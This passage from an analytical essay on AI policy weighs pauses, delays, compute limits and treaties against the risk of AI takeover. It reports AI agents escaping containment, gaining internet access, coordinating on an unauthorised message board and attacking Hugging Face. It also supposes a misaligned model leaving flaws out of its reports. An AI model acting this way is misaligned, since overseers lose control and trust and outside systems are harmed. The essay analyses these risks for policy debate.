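The companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser for the view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. On this view, withholding knowledge only buys time. The companies' decision to withhold it for a while is consistent with that, because the delay only has to last until people have replaced the weak systems. In the meantime, however, outside cryptographers can't judge how serious the weaknesses are, and users can't tell which of their systems to replace first.

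### OpenAI's pauses

For two weeks in August, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, August 2026). From September 20 to October 1, it stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

OpenAI (November 2026) describes the changes in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the barriers meant to contain them. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before release.

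These measures limit what a misaligned model can reach and how long it can act, so they fit the definition of non-technical protection only loosely. They neither align the model nor depend on a solution to alignment. An eleven-day pause barely delays the arrival of dangerous AI, but the measures outlast it, and if the barriers hold, each later training run will be less dangerous than it would have been.

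### Why six weeks of delay became two or three days

On November 30, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. The delay did not follow an incident. The extra time was mainly to better protect the model's parameters against theft and improve its alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

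The AI Futures Project estimated the effect on dangerous capabilities and got a far smaller figure. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that in the group's model, the delay postpones these capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it says this estimate is probably slightly too low.

The gap between six weeks and three days exists because Anthropic postponed one training run and kept its research going. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) lists the activities that make AI more capable: training, experimenting with algorithms, producing and filtering data, and using existing models to help with all of these. During the six weeks, researchers can continue all of them except the postponed run, which can use whatever they have learned since November when it starts in January. The main loss is that the new model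 arrives later to help with further research.

A simplified calculation, much cruder than the group's model, shows how small that loss can be. Suppose the new model would make research faster by a fraction $\delta$. If it arrives 42 days late, research falls behind by

$$42 \times \frac{\delta}{1+\delta}$$

days. With $\delta$ at 6 percent, that is 2.4 days. A result of two to three days corresponds to a new model that speeds up research by between 5 and 8 percent. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the same delay would cost 21 days, and if the company stopped all research for six weeks, it would cost the full 42.

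Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, assess a proposal from OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to limit how well pretrained models are allowed to predict text. They think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for later stages of training to turn one of them into a superhuman AI researcher. They also warn that the limit would create an overhang of unused algorithms, which somebody could steal. They would still welcome the limit, because the overhang would make it harmful only if the later burst of progress did more harm than the extra time did good.

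Some readers doubted that Anthropic had given up anything by pausing. One commenter on a forum post quoting the announcement, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), asked whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the following weeks on later stages anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a false claim made so publicly. Neither had evidence, and outsiders can't check how a company uses its chips.

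### A waiting period for research

Amodei also committed that, for the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that if this rule applied to every new model, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the group's latest model and found a delay of 37 days before superintelligence. Although the 14-day rule sounds smaller than the six-week delay, it may have more effect because it applies repeatedly and affects research directly.

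Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, writes that Anthropic's offer is so inadequate that it left him almost speechless. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days, but the simulated delay is less than half that because researchers keep working during each wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

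Limiting computing power for research would have a larger effect. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that letting companies use at most 15 percent of their computing power to make AI more capable would cause a delay of a year. They say a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to arrange a more durable restriction.

Anthropic's six-week delay hardly changes when models with dangerous capabilities appear, but it could still help protect the company's own model from theft. If Anthropic finishes better security before it trains the model, the model will be protected from its first day. The company will have gained almost nothing if the security work falls behind and training starts in January anyway.

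### Who had to deploy the defence

The cases differ more in who had to act than in how much time they had.

| Restriction | Was a defence available? | Who had to deploy it | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, from April | Yes, but every flaw needed its own fix | About 50 partners, and the maintainers of over 1,000 open-source projects | More than 10,000 serious flaws found by late May, with few fixes at that point |
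| Weaknesses in encryption, December | Yes, the post-quantum standards | Everyone who runs affected systems | Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish by mid-2027 |
| OpenAI's pause, September | Partly, through better containment | OpenAI | Frontier training runs without live internet access |
| Anthropic's delay, from November | Yes against theft, but nothing dependable against misalignment | Anthropic | Due to last until at least January |

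OpenAI's pause was the shortest, and it came with the most definite change. OpenAI controlled the remedy for its own problem and could keep its models idle while it worked. Anthropic is in the same position with its security. Glasswing had months and a powerful tool, but people outside the project had to write the fixes for much of the software. The switch to post-quantum cryptography could run into the same problem on a larger scale, since the standards had been available for two years before the warning and even two leading AI companies had planned to take several more years.

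The comparison rests on four cases from a single year, and containing one's own models may be easier than repairing the world's software. Still, the comparison suggests that a longer buffer helps little without people who have the duty, money and staff to use it.

### Attacks that nobody can defend against

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects to relying on adaptation on the more basic ground that some AI-enabled attacks may have no adequate defence. Software can be easy to defend, because a fix is easy to copy and removes the flaw wherever people install it. An engineered virus could be much harder to stop, because an attacker has to release it only once, while defenders have to detect it, develop a vaccine and reach billions of people. If nothing can close that gap, the world is as vulnerable at the end of the buffer as at the beginning, and only a lasting restriction can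 help.

One reply is that adaptation includes more than blocking an attack. Companies that make synthetic DNA can refuse suspicious orders, which stops some attackers before they have anything to release. Mask stockpiles and better ventilation reduce deaths without stopping the virus. Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation broadly enough to cover all of these measures. They only reduce the danger, but in the formal models that is enough to make a delay useful.

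Others answer that the alternative is worse than the objection assumes. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that enforcing nuclear non-proliferation took extraordinary measures, including an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It says this effort was at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb depends on enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Kemp's research on cheap centrifuges weakens the contrast with AI but does not remove it, because once a capable open-weight model is on the internet, people can run it without uranium or the backing of a state.

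The objection is therefore strong for any attack where even a broad set of measures would leave a catastrophe likely. In that case, a buffer gains only a few more safe years. Finding out by experiment which attacks are of this kind would also be risky, because a developer cannot take back an open-weight model that turns out to enable one. Anyone who wants to rely on adaptation has to test a model for such abilities before releasing it and be willing to keep it restricted if no defence is found.

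### What patching does against a misaligned system

Patching protects against known flaws and mostly against misuse, but it also gives some protection against misaligned systems. A model that escapes from its developer has to break into other computers much as a criminal does, as the OpenAI agent did in July when it broke into Hugging Face. Neither can use a flaw that somebody has already fixed. Encryption also protects against both kinds of threat, because a forged signature is equally useful to a spy and to a model passing off its own instructions as a manager's.

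The protection weakens as the system becomes more capable. A human attacker with a limited budget often gives up on a well-kept network and looks for an easier one. A capable model can check every possibility, and it needs only one to work. If a network has 100 flaws that would each let an attacker in, and its owners independently fix each one with 99 percent probability, there is still a 63 percent chance that at least one remains open. GPT-6 Astra also broke into a network with no deliberately planted flaws, so a list of known flaws would have been little help to the network's defenders.

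A misaligned model may not need to break in, because companies already give AI systems passwords, access to their code and permission to run programs. Patches don't remove access that the owner has granted. OpenAI's measures are more relevant because they restrict what a model can do from inside the company. OpenAI introduced them in response to a model that had got further than it should have, and nobody knows how well they would contain a much more capable one.

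Defenders also increasingly depend on AI to find the flaws. If the model searching the code were misaligned, it could leave a few flaws out of its report. Among 23,019 findings, probably nobody would notice the omissions unless a second model from a different developer had searched the same code.

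## Expert forecasts and policy proposals: what could change during a delay besides alignment

Forecasters who favour slowing down have roughly estimated how much a delay could achieve. Most expect the benefit to come from alignment research, but some of their plans would also use the time for other things.

### From 75 percent to 40

Gan's model starts from a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover if AI is developed at full speed, a figure taken from an example by the AI Futures Project. The group thinks that with a legal cap on risk, the United States could lower that chance to around 40 percent and still stay ahead of China. The group offers these figures "for the sake of example" and is highly uncertain about how fast AI will progress and how hard alignment is.

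Under the cap, independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how likely each company's work is to cause a catastrophe in the coming period. The government would average their estimates and forbid any company to exceed a limit. With three companies, the limit for each would be roughly 1 percent a month. The group compares this with aviation, where the US regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A limit of 1 percent a month is about 14,000 times as high per hour.

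Under this rule, a company would have to become safer before it could move faster. It could choose less efficient methods whose reasoning people can follow, monitor its models more closely, or withdraw a model it caught trying to align its successor to itself. The AI Futures Project doesn't divide the 35-point fall among such measures, but nearly all of them are technical. In Gan's model, the effect of limiting capability research depends heavily on such technical work. The limit greatly lowered the risk when safety research was productive but slightly raised it when safety research achieved nothing.

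The table shows how long laws, institutions and defences would need to produce the same fall on their own. We start with a risk of 75 percent and assume it shrinks by a fixed proportion each year until someone builds the dangerous system.

| Yearly fall in risk | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 10 years | Years needed to reach 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 63 |
| 5% | 71% | 68% | 45% | 12 |
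| 10% | 68% | 61% | 26% | 6 |

The group thinks the United States can gain about a year by acting alone. At 5 percent a year, non-technical protection would then supply less than 4 of the 35 points, and safety research would have to supply the rest.

By December the group had also become less keen on starting with a cap on risk. Lifland refers to a newer post arguing that a cap is not the right way to slow down at present, and prefers limits on the computing power companies use for research. The August proposal had already warned that risk estimates are a matter of judgment, so companies can pressure the assessors, and a hostile government can use the estimates to punish a company it dislikes.

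### One or two years, or ten

Amodei wants the extra year or two mainly for alignment, and does not want a halt. In the November essay, which Lifland quotes, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe AI is possible, and adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The argument therefore assumes that the technical problem can be solved.

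The essay proposes a legal waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a much stronger model to improve later ones. Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, this would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If institutional progress reduced risk by 5 percent a year, five months of it would lower a 75 percent risk to about 73 percent.

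Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up their work. On this view, making the risk very small would take many years. Since the US lead over China is much shorter than that, an international agreement is probably necessary.

The group's own long plan is "AI 2040: Plan A", a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow down and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the group, told a podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that the scenario is a recommendation and not a forecast. It deliberately assumes that the government follows the group's advice. He now has some regrets about the order of events, because almost nothing important happens in the scenario before the deal with China. In practice, serious domestic regulation might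 come first and make the deal easier to reach.

Kokotajlo lists five problems the plan is meant to address, in order of importance: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, a third world war, unemployment, and terrorists with biological weapons. Alignment would solve only the first and could make the second worse, because a chief executive who commanded an army of perfectly obedient superintelligences might be able to take over the country.

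Ten years is also long enough for slow improvements in protection to matter. If they cut the remaining risk by 5 percent each year, a 75 percent risk would fall to about 45 percent, close to what the group expects from a well-run risk cap. This assumes that nobody builds the dangerous system during those ten years and that protection improves at that rate, which nobody has measured.

### "Pause to do what?"

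In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for an immediate pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. He cited podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of misbehaving AI agents. Patel replied that pausing now would increase the risk of an AI takeover, and that anyone proposing a pause should be able to answer "Pause to do what?", according to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026).

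Patel would support a pause just before AI starts to improve itself rapidly, if people used it to make sure that the systems involved were well monitored, robustly aligned and able to align their successors. The last two aims depend on alignment research, so if that research made no progress, the pause would achieve little beyond better monitoring. Patel also warns that a global pause would be hard to sustain and that computing infrastructure would keep accumulating in the meantime.

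Patel's question has other possible answers. A halt might last. Development might resume with fewer rivals and stronger institutions, or after people have learned whether the danger is real. More capable people might also be in charge by then.

### A halt that lasts

A ban that never lapses prevents this particular danger whether or not anyone solves alignment. Even a ban that might lapse can make a catastrophe within a human lifetime much less likely. Suppose again that building the system carries a constant 50 percent risk of catastrophe. If the ban has a 5 percent chance of lapsing each year, the chance of catastrophe within 50 years is about 46 percent. Lowering the yearly chance of a lapse to 1 percent reduces the chance of catastrophe to about 20 percent.

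In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues try to design the more durable kind of ban. The treaty would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Some existing open-weight models were trained with more compute than the upper limit would allow. DeepSeek-R1, for example, used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. People could still use existing models, and the treaty would make exceptions for narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

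The United States and China would lead the coalition through an executive council. Member states would find existing chips, track new ones and put large clusters under inspection. Some research on algorithms would become illegal. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar method would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research. Members would respond to violators first with diplomacy and sanctions, and could go as far as disrupting a project themselves.

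For a delay to last, most governments have to want it, inspectors have to find nearly all the chips, and somebody has to notice secret research. Carlsmith considers the last condition the hardest to meet, because research is harder to monitor than chips. The Biological Weapons Convention had no effective inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after joining it. If governments expect each other to do secret research, each has a reason to do its own, even if they all obey the limits on chips.

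Scher and colleagues rely on there being few people able to do this research, probably thousands or tens of thousands. They would add intelligence work and whistleblower protection to the interviews that Barnett suggests. Carlsmith accepts that a large coalition that controlled computing power could be reasonably confident of preventing dangerous systems for at least a few years, but he thinks the difficulty with algorithms could make a pause of several decades fail.

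Opponents also object to the policing a ban would require. Max Hodak, the founder of a brain-implant company, said on a panel in November that a ban on AI training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). He was responding to Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, who wanted a pause. The objection becomes stronger if better algorithms make dangerous training possible on ordinary computers, because inspectors would then have to watch homes and offices.

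Scher and colleagues agree that monitoring consumer computers would be morally undesirable, and see this as a reason to restrict research early, before such monitoring becomes necessary. They also think the present course carries a greater risk of tyranny, because perhaps one to ten people would control the first aligned superintelligence. But that comparison doesn't help much with the danger of misalignment. If nobody solves alignment, nobody will control a superintelligence, so the surveillance has to be justified by the catastrophe it prevents.

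### Would rivals want to cheat?

Some opponents of an AI ban compare countries that would break it to tax havens. Governments have tried for years to agree on minimum taxes, but any country that stays out can attract a lot of money. A country that breaks an AI ban could gain much more.

Unlike a tax haven, a country that builds superintelligence can endanger itself. In Carlsmith's example, a country that builds it alone faces a 50 percent chance of human extinction, compared with 60 percent if its rival builds it first and 10 percent if both go slowly. If the rival is rushing, it makes sense for the country to rush too, because winning lowers the risk and leads to a better world order if humanity survives.

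When the rival holds back, the best choice depends on how much a government dislikes sharing power. If extinction counts as 0 and a world led by one's own country counts as 1, rushing is worth 0.5 and holding back is worth 0.9 times the value of a shared order. Holding back is therefore better for any government that values a shared order at more than about 0.56. Both countries may then keep to an agreement without being forced, as long as each trusts the other to do so. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them cooperate.

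The result changes if a government thinks the danger is small. Suppose it puts the risk of extinction at 5 percent if it rushes and 1 percent if both go slowly. It would then hold back only if it valued the shared order at more than 0.96. Carlsmith recognises that a government which does not believe in the danger may rush whatever its rivals do, and may not even want an agreement that binds everyone.

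Company leaders have shown some willingness to cooperate on these terms. When Amodei asked the industry in September to slow down, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had dissented two days earlier, and neither Washington nor Beijing took up the proposal. A company gives up little by agreeing in public when nobody enforces the agreement, so this is weak evidence of what these companies would do under a real restriction.

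### Too short or too long?

Other critics worry that a temporary halt could become permanent. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany's government suspended some nuclear power plants for three months, and the suspension became part of a complete phase-out. The same could happen with AI if the law required proof of safety before a pause could end, because nobody knows how to prove that a capable system isn't hiding its intentions. The stock of chips available to train AI would also keep growing, which would make ending the pause look more dangerous every year.

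In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, the forum writer wolajacy (2026) adds an economic reason not to pause. Investors currently finance rapid growth because they expect it to continue. A pause would break that momentum and probably lead to an "AI winter", a long period with little funding in which progress would depend mainly on chips getting cheaper. The writer argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

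The economic argument supports a long delay better than a permanent one. The compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year, or tenfold every 17 months. If budgets stayed flat and computing power per dollar rose only 1.3-fold a year, a tenfold increase would take almost nine years. But compute would still grow, and investors would return once a profitable system looked affordable.

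Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, thinks the risk of never restarting is low. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Grace compares the worry to that of a person on fire who won't let the flames be put out for fear of never getting warm again. If superintelligence would be as valuable as its supporters expect, people are unlikely to forget about it. Grace also thinks stopping dangerous AI soon is far more important than avoiding too much regulation.

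Carlsmith thinks never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, but he doubts that people could keep to such a decision, because restrictions will be too imperfect. He is more worried about the standard for restarting development. In a rough calculation that assumes safe superintelligence would remove other risks, he finds that delay is worth continuing as long as it lowers the risk of misalignment by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year, depending on how much weight one gives to people alive now. Requiring near certainty could therefore prolong a halt after it had stopped being useful.

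Scher and colleagues propose a high but less absolute standard. Their possible conditions for lifting the treaty include a years-long record of solving alignment problems, an established consensus on methods, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious project under global monitoring. If alignment research never succeeds, those conditions are never met, and the treaty is supposed to stay in force. They admit that it may not, because a covert project could get so close to superintelligence that leaders would have to consider ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

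It is hard to argue both that a ban would be permanent and that it would only buy time. If governments could enforce a ban and would probably never lift it, it would prevent the danger altogether. A critic can reply that a weakly enforced ban would fail and a harsh one would last, but the critic then concedes that delay isn't inherently futile, and the question becomes how much enforcement people should accept.

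### Fewer rivals and stronger institutions

The number of developers can affect the danger even if none of their systems gets safer. In the AI Futures Project's example, three companies each run a risk of catastrophe of about 1 percent a month, and together they reach a 40 percent chance after about 17 months. One company with the same monthly risk would reach 16 percent in that time, and five would reach 57 percent.

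The calculation adds up the companies' hazards, which is right if their failures are largely independent. If they all use the same training methods and any resulting flaw is fatal, one company could be almost as dangerous as five. Having fewer developers may also have a second benefit, because in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a crowded race gives each developer less reason to spend on safety.

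A delay doesn't by itself reduce the number of developers, and one that holds back only the leaders is likely to increase it. For a delay to reduce the number, restrictions have to cover followers too, and some institution has to control how development resumes. Carlsmith therefore dislikes the idea of a single pause after which the race continues as before. He prefers a lasting regime in which developers need approval for every new level of capability.

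Within one country, approving AI systems could work like aviation regulation. The regulator inspects aircraft without building any, and competing manufacturers don't have to share their secrets. Approval is much harder between hostile countries. To approve an American system, an international body would need detailed knowledge of how it works, and the US government would assume that some of the staff report to Beijing. Any leaked methods could help secret projects elsewhere. The treaty could rule out all approvals, but that would give up the chance to restart development safely.

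"AI 2040" proposes making all AI research public. This would make cheating on the agreement easier for governments to detect, and companies would have less reason to pursue discoveries they couldn't keep to themselves. But the leading country would give up its advantage in algorithms, and if the agreement collapsed, everyone would start again with the same methods, which could leave a larger number of serious rivals than before.

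Concentration of power is the main objection to having fewer developers. A single international project, or one country strong enough to stop everyone else, would face no competitive pressure, but little would restrain its leaders if they abused their position. Carlsmith calls this the most salient way restricting AI could do more harm than good. He also thinks safety advocates have been too reluctant to admit that democracies could lose ground to authoritarian countries.

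Defenders of a delay reply that unrestricted development also concentrates power, and does so before anyone has built checks on it. Extra years could give countries time to divide oversight among several independent bodies, require transparency, and set expiry dates for emergency powers. It is uncertain whether governments would use the time this way. The AI Futures Project recommends starting early with mild rules, such as requiring companies to devote 5 to 20 percent of their computing power to safety research and publish the results. Regulators would then have some experience before having to enforce stricter ones.

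Better security is a more immediate way to limit the number of rivals. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models' parameters and research secrets. In Patel's (2026) summary of the argument in *Paul Christiano*, China could otherwise steal a superintelligence while it was still developing, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano, speaking as a private citizen, puts the chance of disaster at 50 percent if companies press ahead as fast as they can.

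Securing a model against theft lets people keep the option of stopping, even though it does not align the model. Christiano expects to need that option, because he thinks no current approach to alignment has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The benefit disappears if companies treat good security as permission to develop AI faster.

### When one company stops

A company can stop without anyone else's agreement. Carlsmith distinguishes between slowing down only until others catch up, which keeps the company's position but gains no more time than it was ahead, and dropping out of the race altogether, which can be permanent but leaves the frontier to others.

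Whether dropping out makes the world safer depends on how the companies' risks combine. If each of the three companies in the AI Futures Project's example adds its own danger, one dropping out lowers the total risk from 40 percent to about 29 percent, as long as the others don't speed up. But if only the winner's care matters, as in Carlsmith's example of two countries, dropping out can increase the risk. For instance, the risk rises by 10 percentage points if a cautious developer with a 50 percent risk drops out and a rival with a 60 percent risk wins instead.

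Companies tend to reason in the second way, which gives each of them an excuse to continue. Each can believe that it is the careful developer, though they can't all be right. Carlsmith lists reasons for leaving that don't depend on the immediate effect. A company might leave to reduce the pressure on others to race, to follow the policy it would want everyone in its position to follow, or because it has decided that it must not be the one to destroy humanity. It could also give away its safety research, although this helps less if the research doesn't lead to a solution.

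While one country pauses, governments can negotiate a joint pause. Lifland wants US companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and wants the time used for negotiations. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, US companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing. The pause would then have reduced the American lead. But if the United States refused to pause until China agreed, each side could end up waiting for the other, and neither would ever pause.

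### Finding out whether the danger is real

A delay could lower the risk by producing evidence, even if the evidence only showed people that they should not continue. In a hypothetical case, superintelligence has a 50 percent chance of being dangerous. Building it leads to catastrophe 80 percent of the time if it is dangerous and does no harm if it isn't, so building it now carries a 40 percent risk of catastrophe.

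Now suppose that several years of study would expose the danger in 70 percent of the cases where it exists, without false alarms, and that developers would then hold back for good. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 12 percent, even without any progress on alignment. If developers ignored half of the warnings, it would be 26 percent. Evidence therefore helps only if there is some way to act on it, which is why Carlsmith wants governments to build "the brakes" before they are sure they need them.

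Experts disagree a great deal about questions that a few years would help to settle. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 at more than 50 percent, while the researcher Ege Erdil puts it at about 20 percent. They also disagree about how well the good behaviour of most current models predicts how later ones will treat people. But if development stops during those years, forecasters may learn less about either question.

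Opponents of a pause think its greatest drawback is that it would limit alignment researchers to studying systems weaker than the ones they worry about. Engineers usually make complicated things safe by building them, watching them fail and correcting the faults, and alignment researchers can do this only with the models they have. The opponents point to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had no general language system to study. Much of their work was theoretical, and little of it proved useful for the models that followed.

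An overhang of unused computing power could damage the process again when the halt ended. If the computing power available per dollar doubled every two and a half years, it would be 16 times greater after a decade. Developers suddenly allowed to use it might skip the intermediate stages at which mistakes are small enough to correct. Lifting the restriction gradually would help, but nobody is likely to follow a careful schedule if an agreement collapses in a crisis.

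These objections are serious for a long freeze on everything, but weaker for a halt that starts now and lets researchers study existing frontier models, since those models already do things their developers don't fully understand. In the July incident that ended with the attack on Hugging Face, independent testers found that roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had used an unauthorised message board and exchanged about 70,000 messages in a week. About 700 then took part in the attack, Tech Times UK reports. Researchers could spend years finding out why this happened, and would have more computing power to do so if companies used less of it to train successors.

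Learning by building also works only if people survive the failures. The AI Futures Project argues that risk assessments have to look ahead, because one irreversible failure is unacceptable and investigating it afterwards would be useless. Scher and colleagues add that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear. They would set the limit well below the suspected danger, even though this makes the evidence less direct.

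The AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" for an international agreement, to prevent a jump at the end of a delay. Carlsmith discusses a similar idea, in which countries put approved data centres where others could attack them if cooperation broke down. That would discourage a country from leaving the agreement to exploit its stock of chips, but it would also make a political dispute more likely to turn into a military one.

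Stopping early might also hurt the public's understanding. Patel's episode with Kokotajlo and Erdil includes the line "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." If a government pauses before voters have seen what AI can do, they may have little patience with the costs. But officials who wait for a clear milestone may not recognise it until developers have passed more dangerous ones. The AI Futures Project's staff disagree about whether strong restrictions would help today, but they all support them by the time AI fully automates coding. They also all want a moderate version now so that people can learn to run it.

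### More capable people in charge

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence built with present methods would cause extinction. They do not think today's researchers can solve alignment in time. Carlsmith describes their alternative as "pause and enhance", which means stopping AI, using the time to make some people more intelligent than the greatest living geniuses, and having those people work on alignment.

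This would need an exceptionally durable halt. Carlsmith expects methods that change the biological brain to take more than a decade, because scientists have to develop them, create the enhanced people and then wait for those people to do the work. Altering the genes of embryos, for example, might take five years to develop, and the children would need about 25 more to become researchers. A ban with a 5 percent chance of lapsing each year has only a 21 percent chance of lasting those 30 years. If the yearly chance of lapsing were 2 percent, the ban would have a 55 percent chance of lasting that long.

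Computer copies of human brains could be faster, since people could run many of them at high speed. Carlsmith thinks the technology is still far away, and cites a 2025 estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly. AI could speed up the research, but the restriction would then have to permit a lot of AI use, and later enough computing power to run the copies. Carlsmith thinks AI systems that do alignment research are likely to be ready sooner and are a better use of the time.

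People with enhanced intelligence would not necessarily have better motives. They might seek power for some of the same reasons researchers worry that AI might, and everyone else would have to decide how far to trust them. Creating people for a task would also raise ethical questions about how to treat them.

The proposal is mostly a slower way to reach a technical solution. If alignment is impossible, or if even the enhanced researchers fail to solve it, they could lower the risk only by making better decisions, such as recognising that nobody should build the system and designing a lasting agreement not to. Ordinary people can already work on those tasks. Carlsmith mentions that a delay could also be used to improve collective reasoning, coordination and decision-making, after which people could reconsider whether to build advanced AI at all. That work could start before a new generation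 grows up, although nobody has estimated how quickly it would reduce the danger.
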